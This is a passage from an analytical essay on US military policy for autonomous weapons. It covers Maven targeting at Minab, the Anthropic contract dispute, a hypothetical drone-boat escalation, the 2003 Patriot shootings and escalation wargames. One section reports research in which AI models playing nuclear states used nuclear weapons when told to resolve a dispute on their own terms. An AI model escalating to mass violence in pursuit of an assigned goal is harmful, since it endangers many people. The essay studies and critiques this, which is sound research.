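20 × 12 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 864 seconds, or about 14 minutes of one person's time per target.

Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumptions for 1,000 targets | Review time per target |
|---|---|
| One officer approves every target in 24 hours without a break | 86 seconds |
| 20 people work 12 hours each, and four of them check each target | 216 seconds for each check |
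| 20 people work 12 hours each, and one of them checks each target | 864 seconds |
| 20 people spread the review over the 30 days before the war, 12 hours a day | 25,920 seconds (7.2 hours) |
| 2,000 people work 12 hours each on the opening day | 86,400 seconds (24 hours) |

The fourth row may be closest to the truth for fixed sites such as bases, which planners could have studied long before the war. The 86-second figure is the most time a single commander could have given each target if every approval took place on the day. It doesn't estimate how long anyone spent on the school, because the school's label came from an existing database.

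The pace then dropped to about 300 targets a day. Central Command's count had passed 13,000 by 9 April, so forces struck roughly 12,000 in the 40 days after the opening day. A single approving officer working around the clock would have had nearly five minutes for each target. But planners presumably found more of these targets during the war and had less time to study them before the strikes.

Maven's supporters can reply that most of the time it saves was never spent on judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. By that estimate, the 24 hours per target in the table's last row would include 43 minutes of analysis. If Maven collected all the data, twenty people could spend up to 14 minutes analysing each target. The software would make up for most of the lost staff, but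 analysis per target would still fall by two thirds. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but the evidence it cites is mostly about speed and staffing.

More time would have saved the school only if somebody had used it to compare old and new photographs. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides, and says militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm.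 Recorded harm increased after Maven was introduced, though that alone doesn't establish that the software was responsible.

### Proposals for the rewrite

President Trump's June 2026 order to rewrite the directive prompted two proposals about software. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would count software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. Their definition covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, whether the agent is inside a munition or is a program that commands one.

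Bondar and Mande argue that the existing test is already about function. It depends on who selects the target, so it should not matter whether the selecting happens in the drone or in a program that directs a thousand drones. Their evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine's Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and tracks whose drone is where. They expect software like this to eventually choose targets and assign weapons by itself. If the definition covers only the munition, the program that makes the lethal decision will not be subject to the testing and accountability that the directive requires.

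This seems right for software that issues its own orders to fire, but it would do little about Maven as forces used it in Iran, because people ordered those strikes. Bondar and Mande also describe the scope more broadly, as any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven, but the wording has no obvious limit and could also include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to bombers. Officials would need to choose between this version and the narrow one, which leaves out today's software.

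Developers may update command software every week, far more often than three senior officials could review it. The officials might instead approve a general plan for updates, which would be a weaker check. Bondar and Mande would probably accept somewhat looser review, because their larger aim is to field this software faster. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using autonomous weapons in battle.

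Writing in Just Security, Noah Tan proposes a smaller change. He would keep the existing categories, define specific target groups more tightly, and have the directive state how AI agents fit into them. His example is Scale AI's description of "agentic warfare", in which software would plan, test and carry out multistep actions alongside human staff. He also expects autonomy to move from single weapons to networks of platforms, which would make any policy written around weapon systems harder to apply.

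Tan's approach is easier to apply, and it would avoid sending ordinary staff software to senior officials. But a tighter definition of a target group only helps when a weapon or program picks targets from a group. At Minab the target was one building at known coordinates, so no definition of a group would have changed its classification. Tan is right that the directive should address agents, but he doesn't say which category they belong in. An agent that drafts a strike plan for a commander is giving advice. If it also moves a drone into position and asks the commander only for final approval, it has already made most of the decisions the commander is approving.

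A different approach is to regulate how people use the software, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would do some of this by requiring human judgment in military AI and records of the data and logic used to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Of the three approaches, this one would be the most directly relevant to a case like Minab, because investigators could see what the software had shown the people who chose the target.

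### The dispute with Anthropic

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks, and the Department expanded its own work with the company in a July 2025 contract. The Department had accepted Anthropic's terms, which restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

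In January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" force. The Department then wanted to renegotiate the contract to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and by February the dispute was public. The Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which requires the Department's other suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

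The war began while Claude was still part of Maven. Responsible Statecraft reported that forces kept using Claude in Iran despite the ban because the Department would not phase it out without a replacement. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and would never be again. By early June, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, and Anthropic was challenging the supply-chain label in court, with mixed results.

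The Department can argue that it doesn't need a supplier to restrict autonomous weapons because its own directive already does. An official told NOTUS in June that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". One can also fairly object to letting a company decide what an elected government's forces may do with equipment they depend on in a war. Bondar and Mande want the military to own its command software partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions".

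The objection about who should decide is stronger than the claim that a supplier's restriction is redundant. The restriction would still matter if the Department approved a fully autonomous weapon. "Any lawful use" is also a looser limit than the directive, because a use could break Department policy without breaking the law. A contract that permitted every lawful use would not by itself let the supplier object to such a use.

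A contract could require the Department to follow its own policy as well as the law. If the clause referred to whatever policy was in force, the Department could change the supplier's terms by rewriting the directive. A clause that named the 2023 version could keep those rules binding after a rewrite, but they would still allow any autonomous weapon that senior officials approved.

Anthropic's restriction also had a gap because it applied only to fully autonomous weapons. It did not prevent Claude from helping to find and rank targets for people to approve. A supplier worried about another Minab would need different terms, such as a requirement that the software show reviewers the age of the intelligence behind each recommendation.

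## Does the directive stop machines from escalating a conflict?

The 2023 directive guards against escalation only indirectly. The word "escalation" does not appear in it. Its rules are meant to prevent unintended engagements, but a conflict can escalate without one. For example, if a commander shoots down a rival's drone and the rival responds with missiles, the conflict has escalated even though every weapon did what its users intended.

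In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Tom Shugart, a retired Navy submarine commander, separates accidental from inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation follows from an accident or an unplanned incident. In the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, bad weather and false radar returns led Americans to perceive a torpedo attack that apparently never happened, and the United States went on to enter the Vietnam War directly. Inadvertent escalation follows from a planned action with consequences its planners did not expect, as when Germany's march through Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war. The directive is much better suited to preventing accidental escalation than inadvertent escalation.

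### How a weapon could widen a fight

The simplest way for a machine to escalate a conflict is to malfunction. For example, a coding error could make a drone treat fishing boats as warships. Most of the directive's technical rules address this kind of failure, including those on testing, protection against hacking, and controls that let a trained operator switch functions off.

A weapon can also work as designed in a situation that nobody foresaw. For example, a program that treats any fast object heading for a ship as a missile could mistake a returning pilot with a broken radio for one. The directive counts unanticipated battlefield situations as a cause of failure, so the duty to minimise failures covers this case in principle, but testers can't write tests for situations they haven't thought of. The time-and-area limit helps, because a weapon that searches a small area for a short time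 will encounter fewer unforeseen situations.

Two sides' weapons can react to each other and start a fight that neither government ordered, even if both sides' software works perfectly. Scharre discusses this as a "flash war". The directive comes closest to addressing it by requiring tests against "adaptive adversaries" and analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Those rules help only as far as American testers can guess how the rival's software behaves. Shugart lists several things that the United States and China could not readily verify about each other's drones, including whether a drone is operating autonomously and what rules of engagement it is programmed to follow in an emergency. Testers can model one rival drone that holds fire until attacked and another that shoots at anything within a kilometre, without knowing which one American forces will face.

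Officials have known for years that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. A national commission on AI warned that unchecked global use of these weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". According to the Arms Control Association, four pages of the commission's 756-page report cover a few modest steps for reducing the danger.

### Six drone boats near a disputed reef

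Suppose a US ally and a rival power both claim a reef. To support the ally, the US Navy sends six armed drone boats to patrol a 30-kilometre square of sea for 12 hours. Their weapons can fire by themselves at anything that attacks the group. An operator on a destroyer 150 kilometres away watches all six over a data link and can stop any of them from firing. The rival has four armed patrol drones over the same water and a patrol ship with 40 people aboard.

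In the fifth hour, one of the drones flies at a boat to photograph it:

| Time after first alert | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A drone 2 kilometres away turns towards a boat at 144 kilometres an hour, and the operator's screen shows a warning |
| 35 seconds | The drone comes within 600 metres, and the boat shoots it down |
| 40 seconds | A second drone, programmed to fire at whatever destroys another drone, hits the boat |
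| 45 seconds | The other five boats, which share their sightings, fire at the three remaining drones |
| 60 seconds | The patrol ship jams the boats' data link |
| 75 seconds | The boats' software identifies the ship as the source of the attack |

The boats' weapons would probably not need senior approval, because they defend deployed uncrewed vessels, select only equipment as targets and have a supervising operator. So the first binding rules in this case are the duties of the combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of American operations in the region. Under paragraph 2.12 of the 2023 text, combatant commanders must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification, training and approval. They must also use it with appropriate care, follow the rules of engagement and include it in their mission planning.

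If the Navy had tested the boats only against attack drones in open water, the commander would have good reason to keep them away from a reef where surveillance drones fly past all day. The commander also could not order the boats to hunt the patrol drones without senior approval under paragraph 2.12, because that would take them outside the defensive exemption. But the paragraph does not require the commander to consider how the rival would react to armed boats in water it claims, which is probably the most important decision in the encounter. An official could treat this as part of "appropriate care" or leave it out.

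The rules of engagement could deal with escalation directly, and commanders can change them during a crisis, far faster than anyone could revise the directive. Suppose the rules allow the boats to fire only at an attacker. Software can't recognise an attack as such, so someone has to define an attacker by measurements, for example as any drone that flies straight at a boat at more than 100 kilometres an hour and comes within 600 metres. The photographing drone fits that definition, and the rival may have sent it to find out what makes the boats fire. Shugart notes that an adversary might provoke an uncrewed system to learn about its programming.

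The supervising operator has 35 seconds to notice the warning, look at the right boat among six, judge what the drone is doing and hold fire. That is possible, but if holding fire is a mistake, the drone reaches the boat 15 seconds later, so most operators would probably let the weapon fire.

It is hard to say whether this first shot is an unintended engagement. The commander meant to destroy attackers, and this drone was taking pictures. But the commander also approved a rule that treats such a drone as an attacker, and the boat followed the rule. The glossary does not specify whether "intend" refers to the purpose of the rule or to the rule itself. If it refers to the rule itself, nothing has failed, and the duty to minimise failures does not apply to the shot.

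The directive does little from the fortieth second on. It doesn't bind the rival's software, and although the operator can still stop the American weapons, doing so would leave the boats under fire.

Jamming then cuts the operator's link to the boats. Boats that stop shooting whenever they lose the link would meet the supervision requirement, but the rival could disarm them with a transmitter. Boats that keep shooting would be harder to defeat, but nobody could call them off. Like the networked weapons in the defence exemption, these boats arguably don't count as operator-supervised, so the Navy should have sought senior approval for them, though disputing their classification would not help anyone at the reef.

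The most dangerous moment is when the software identifies the ship. A crewed ship counts as a materiel target, so nothing in the directive, including the exemption, forbids the boats from firing at it. The rules of engagement could forbid attacks on crewed vessels without a direct order. Engineers would have to build this rule into the software, and the boats would have to tell crewed ships from uncrewed ones, but the rule would do more to contain this fight than anything in the directive.

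If the ship withdrew beyond the authorized area, the time-and-area limit would require the boats to break off, since they could not receive further operator input with the link jammed. Inside the area, the limit would have no effect for the remaining seven hours of the patrol.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The example with the boats is hypothetical, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot systems twice shot down friendly aircraft even though people were supervising these fast defensive weapons.

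Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

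According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide. The summary lists a long chain of contributing causes:

- The criteria in the Patriot's computer drew on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado matched them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
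- The battery had not loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.
- Training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

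US Central Command's own investigation put more weight on the aircraft's faulty equipment. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and the military did not charge or discipline anyone. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but concluded that the rules themselves were "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft.

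On 2 April, two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his carrier. This time soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the published summary of the investigation didn't give details. In another incident, an American jet pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

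The Defense Science Board (2005) examined all three incidents. Patriot had done well against missiles, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, at least eight of them successfully. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The system's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

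The numbers also show how little a good test record would have guaranteed. Two shootings in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500. If each sortie counts as one trial, a weapon with that failure rate would get through the 3,000 flawless trials discussed earlier about 86% of the time:

(1 − 1/20,500)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

So a weapon could pass a very demanding test and still kill three people on its own side within a month.

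Patriot did this work in a role that the 2023 text would probably exempt from senior review, so no official outside the service would have to verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. That check is the most likely to expose criteria this broad, but I would not give this point too much weight.

Senior officials would have reviewed Patriot years before the war, with heavy missile attacks in mind, and might well have approved it. Most of the problems in Kuwait arose locally, after such a review would have taken place: the missing code, the equipment in transit, and the criteria that nobody had adjusted to Iraq's actual arsenal. The regional commander handles these matters, so paragraph 2.12 looks like the better safeguard, provided commanders take it seriously.

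Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational testing office, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot batteries could not tell a missile from an aeroplane, "they need much more restrictive rules of engagement".

The people killed in the 2003 shootings were Americans and allies, so the shootings led to inquiries. If a battery had mistakenly shot down a Russian or Chinese aircraft during a crisis, that country's government would have had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Someone might also cause such a mistake on purpose. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, so that host countries would restrict American access to bases and airspace.

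The ordinary approval process matters more for exempt weapons because it is the only one they go through. In November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to reform that process for counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Troops under drone attack have a strong claim to faster deliveries. But many counter-drone weapons are likely to be exempt because they are supervised and defensive, and faster approval leaves less time to catch another overly broad set of criteria.

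### What wargames have found

No two countries have yet confronted each other mainly with autonomous weapons, so much of the evidence on how machines react to each other comes from wargames. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, ran a wargame set in a future where China dominates its region. The United States, Japan and South Korea try to counter its power, and all of them have AI and autonomous systems.

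In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also switched their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, which is worrying because it meant giving up some control. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but the game changed once the fighting reached people.

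RAND called the study exploratory and drew these lessons from a single game. There was no matching game with only crewed forces, so it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from autonomy rather than from the scenario or the players. The machines' behaviour also depended on assumptions about software that did not exist yet. The game is good evidence that escalation at machine speed is possible, but very weak evidence of how likely it is.

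An experiment with a comparison group suggests the opposite. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and told each that a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told it was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. None of the drone teams launched an attack, and some joked about the loss. All three other teams planned airstrikes, and most also sent troops across the border to recover the bodies.

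Seven teams are too few for statistical conclusions, and they responded to a script rather than a live opponent. Lin-Greenberg also studied a remotely piloted drone and a response that people had time to discuss, so his result doesn't contradict RAND's. Both studies suggest that deaths matter more than destroyed machines. In the encounter at the reef, the two governments might accept the loss of the drones and boats if the shooting stopped before it reached the ship. A rule about crewed vessels would be so valuable because the ship has 40 people aboard.

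Destroying or capturing a drone can still raise tensions, because countries have not agreed on how serious an act it is. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the case to illustrate how unclear the thresholds for escalation are. It adds that leaders may be more willing to escalate deliberately when they have no crew at risk.

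Newer games have used AI models as players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, September 2026) describes three versions of a game in which AI models ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first two versions, the models set their own aims and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne had earlier found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations.

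League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or other features of their design made the difference. They say most wargames have the same problem, with too few runs and too little control over the variables. Their models played governments rather than weapons, but their hypothesis suggests that reviewers of a weapon's software could usefully ask what goal its designers gave it. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird imagines weapons that engineers have programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity. If the enemy slowed its attacks to make room for talks, such weapons might treat the pause as a chance to advance. They could still pass all seven of the directive's checks before fielding, because none of the checks covers recognising restraint.

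Other researchers worry about the decision to start fighting. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes war politically easier, so small conflicts between well-matched rivals become more likely, and these can grow. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) supports part of this with a game-theory model in which autonomous weapons can make war more attractive by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits, though none of these effects is certain. A survey for the same project found that robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for a proposed intervention. The directive could do little about any of this, because it governs how the Department builds and uses weapons, and presidents decide whether to go to war.

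### Would commanders hold back anyway?

Scharre and Horowitz have both argued that commanders have little use for a weapon they can't predict, because it could hit their own troops or start a fight they don't want. If so, the directive may mostly formalize restraint that the armed forces would show anyway.

There is some evidence that militaries will accept limits on automated weapons. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that after the Patriot shootings, commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode. In 2024, Shugart tested safety rules for drones in a tabletop exercise with experts, set in a future crisis in the South China Sea. The players concluded that the United States should adopt such rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart told Breaking Defense (*Avoiding accidental armageddon*, 2024) that Washington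 would concede little, "because that's how we'd likely program" its uncrewed vehicles. Chinese military doctrine also places a high value on keeping effective control in a crisis.

A written rule can still be useful even if most people would follow it anyway. It binds less cautious commanders too, and it requires programmes to fund tests that a contractor in a hurry would skip. The Patriot record also gives mixed support to the idea that armed forces are cautious without a rule. They trained crews to trust the automatic mode, and commanders restricted it after three people had died.

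Competition over speed is the main reason to doubt that restraint would last. Shugart argues that in naval warfare the side that first attacks effectively is likely to win, and that China's forces rely heavily on missiles and surprise. A government that fears losing most of its fleet in the first few minutes has a reason to shoot early and to let machines do it. Laird makes a similar point about Russia in a RAND commentary, arguing that the mere presence of weapons that decide at machine speed could push an opponent to strike first, before its leaders have time to seek a diplomatic solution.

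Jamming also encourages the use of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says lethal autonomous weapons are expected to be used mainly in operations without reliable communications. It also reports that senior officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop them if its competitors do. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, as saying he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" to gain a month's time. Neither side in such a fight could count on keeping its data links. In September 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because the Department's purchasing was not keeping up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

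A commander who expects to lose the link has to decide beforehand what the weapons may do without it. Delegating in advance is easy to reconcile with the directive, but as in the two-day search for tanks, the commander has to make the judgment before knowing the facts. At the reef, an officer might have approved return fire in the morning, when the nearest patrol ship was 80 kilometres away.

The argument from restraint is fairly convincing for peacetime patrols and wars against weak opponents, where American commanders can wait without much risk, but much less convincing for a crisis with China or Russia, where escalation would do the most damage. Shugart himself expects limits on lethal autonomy would probably be "swept aside under the pressure of large-scale combat".

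### The separate rule for nuclear weapons

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, which is a firmer commitment than anything in the directive. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The nuclear commitment is firmer than the directive because it requires a person to take part, while the directive requires only a design that allows "appropriate" judgment. The commitment also has no exemption for defence against a sudden attack and no waiver for urgent military need. An official who let software launch a nuclear missile would clearly have broken the commitment, whereas the Navy could argue for years about whether the boats at the reef complied with the directive.

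The nuclear promise is also easier to keep, because only the president can order a nuclear strike, nuclear weapons are few compared with drones, and a government gains little by launching them a few seconds sooner. Shugart's proposals for the United States and China likewise treat nuclear weapons more strictly. Either side could suspend the safety rules for drones at any time, except for the ban on arming them with nuclear weapons.

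Like the directive, the commitment is policy that a later administration could withdraw. The commitment also does not prohibit software that advises the president. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* considers this use much more likely than machines firing nuclear weapons by themselves.

The commitment also wouldn't stop conventional weapons from making nuclear war more likely. Laird describes a war in the Baltic around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO wants only to expel an invading army. But Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the radars and command networks under attack, so Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still could. This could happen even if people made every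 nuclear decision on both sides.

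## Is the directive a prohibition or a rule of procedure?

The 2023 directive is mostly a rule of procedure. It does not ban any class of weapon that a military is likely to want. It sets standards for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and requires some autonomous weapons to go through a review that can end in refusal. Critics and defenders largely agree on this description but disagree about whether such a policy restrains anything, and the Department has published too little about its reviews to settle the question.

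### Bans, standards and procedures

A ban rules out a class of weapon no matter how well it works. For example, a 1995 international protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people, and making such a laser more accurate would not make it legal. A standard rules out weapons that fall short in some respect, so engineers can satisfy it by improving the design. A procedure specifies who decides and what they must examine, and a weapon's sponsor satisfies it by persuading them.

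The main clauses of the 2023 text sort like this:

| Clause | Kind of rule | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Designs must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Standard | A weapon that leaves commanders no real choice about using force |
| Attacks must end within the time and area that users intend | Standard | A weapon with no limits on where or how long it operates |
| Tests must give "sufficient confidence" in the weapon | Standard | A weapon that does badly in tests |
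| Users must follow the law of war | Standard, taken from existing law | Unlawful attacks |
| Services may support only weapons that are feasible, lawful and consistent with the directive's standards | Standard | A service's backing for a weapon that fails the other standards |
| Three officials must approve some autonomous weapons, twice | Procedure | Any such weapon that one of them refuses |
| Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption | Procedure | An unapproved change of use |
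| The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review | Procedure | Nothing, since it removes a requirement |
| Foreign sales go through the existing export process | Procedure | A sale that export officials refuse |

The directive's time-and-area rule comes closest to a ban, which is why Scharre can say that the Department cannot field a weapon without time and area limits. Horowitz says that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The two statements are compatible because a military service can satisfy the rule with even a very generous limit.

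The approval clause works like a licence. A service may not begin formal development until the officials agree, so it cannot begin if they never answer. If they refuse, the Department of Defense flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system", which is as absolute as any ban but applies only to the weapon they examined. The directive does not stop the service from changing the design and asking again, and it does not bind later officials to an earlier refusal.

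### How people came to think it was a ban

The 2012 text confused people on both sides of the debate. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, Human Rights Watch mischaracterised it as "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons".

Some senior officers made a similar mistake. In February 2021, Colonel Pelini, of the Pentagon's counter-drone office, claimed that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. Two months later, General John Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said that for a lethal effect against a person "you have to have a human in that decision-making process", and that he thought this was well within current policy. Gregory Allen corrects both men in his CSIS article.

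Part of the trouble was how the 2012 text presented its exemptions. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023) reports that Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the revision should make them read as exemptions from the senior review "rather than a list of what you can or can't do". The revision apparently did not work, as Horowitz was still complaining in 2025 that the myth of a ban created "imaginary — and then real" barriers because people inside the Department avoided autonomy for fear of the bureaucracy.

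Programme managers may plausibly have held back for this reason, but the public evidence is thin. It consists mainly of the two officers' remarks and the account of Horowitz, who worked on the policy and wants the Department to adopt more autonomy. Neither he nor Allen names a project that anyone abandoned because of the misunderstanding. If this did happen often, the directive was for some years more restrictive in practice than its text required.

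### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic begin by noting that the directive contains no ban. Even a weapon that picks out individual people to kill can go ahead if three officials approve it. According to the directive's 2023 glossary, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging targets might be the right policy for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

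The critics also argue that the substitutes for a ban are weak. The central standard is undefined, so officials can find that almost any design meets it. Those officials belong to the institution that wants the weapon, as do the lawyers who review it, most of the people who test it and every member of the working group. If the military need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. Scharre, who is broadly sympathetic to the policy, calls the waiver an "escape clause". He also noticed that the 2012 text joined the officials who could request a waiver with "and", while the 2023 version uses "or". In theory, a single official can now request a waiver, whereas all of them may previously have had to agree.

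Human Rights Watch also objects that the directive does nothing to limit the spread of these weapons. It permits foreign sales that pass the ordinary export checks, and once a buyer has the weapon, the United States no longer has exclusive control over it.

Klare, of the Arms Control Association, goes further and argues that the 2023 revision makes approval easier. Designers now have a flow chart, an advisory working group and a checklist of requirements. He told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant to give "a green light to commanders and project managers". Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the same outlet that the directive is "not a policy of self-restraint".

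Klare's weakest evidence is the phrase "sufficient confidence," which appears six times in the 2023 text. He takes it to signal that a weapon will win approval if its designers complete the steps. The sentence he has in mind reads that testing and training "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work. But the Department ordinarily uses "will" to state an obligation, so the sentence more likely requires tests good enough to justify confidence. Scharre reads it that way and considers it a softer demand than the 2012 wording, under which the measures had to "ensure" the result. On Scharre's reading, it is fair to criticize the standard as looser, but the phrase does not support Klare's claim about approval.

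The complaint that the Department judges its own cause also needs qualifying. The three officials do not work for the service that proposes the weapon, and any one of them can stop it. Services compete for money and missions, so officials outside them have some reason to be sceptical of their proposals. The arrangement is much less reassuring when the Department's leadership wants the weapons quickly, because the under secretaries serve under that leadership and nobody outside the Department sees the decision.

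### The defenders' case

The directive's defenders answer that critics fault it for not prohibiting weapons, which it was never meant to do. When the 2023 text came out, Horowitz said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. Allen told Defense One that the Department believes in a high procedural and technical bar for autonomous weapons, "but not a ban".

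In their view, existing law already supplies the prohibitions. Horowitz writes that a weapon nobody could use in compliance with the law of war would fail the legal review with or without the directive. The government also argues that a general ban would lead to more deaths. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, cited by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

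The appeal to the law of war is sound but limited. The law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. It has no rule about whether a person or a machine chooses the target. If engineers could build a drone that reliably identified enemy soldiers, the legal review would give officials no clear reason to refuse it. Campaigners who think a machine should never choose a target need a new rule, and citing the existing ones does not address their objection.

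The defenders also claim that the review deters weak proposals. Allen counted 11 requirements in the 2012 review beyond the usual ones and called the process "incredibly rigorous".

Horowitz describes the same kind of review very differently, as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist", which places no undue burden on a service. It is hard to accept both arguments in full, because a review that only repeats what every weapon has to show anyway should deter few sponsors, and one that deters many is a burden. The best way to reconcile them is that a service has to answer familiar questions in front of three senior people who can say no, instead of its own staff. That would deter sponsors with poor evidence and take up some of the others' time.

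Horowitz adds that troops who hesitate to use a good weapon may trust it more once senior officials have reviewed it. He and Klare both think a clear procedure makes autonomous weapons easier to field, but they disagree about whether that is desirable.

### What the Department has disclosed

During the directive's first decade, the Department said whether any weapon had gone through the senior review. A spokesperson in 2019 and Horowitz in 2022 both indicated that none had yet.

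The Department stopped answering questions about reviews at about the time of the 2023 revision. At a briefing that January, an official told campaigners that the Department was constantly discussing whether particular weapons fell under the directive, but that he could not comment on individual ones. The change could mean that a review had begun, but it could also be ordinary caution, because if the Department answered "none" every year until a review began, its first refusal to answer would reveal the review.

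The question became harder to avoid in August 2023, when Deputy Secretary Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to keep pace with China. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported little dispute among scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A spokeswoman would not tell him whether the Department was formally assessing any for deployment. Replicator is not evidence that a review took place, because unarmed drones are outside the directive and armed ones are exempt if an operator selects their targets.

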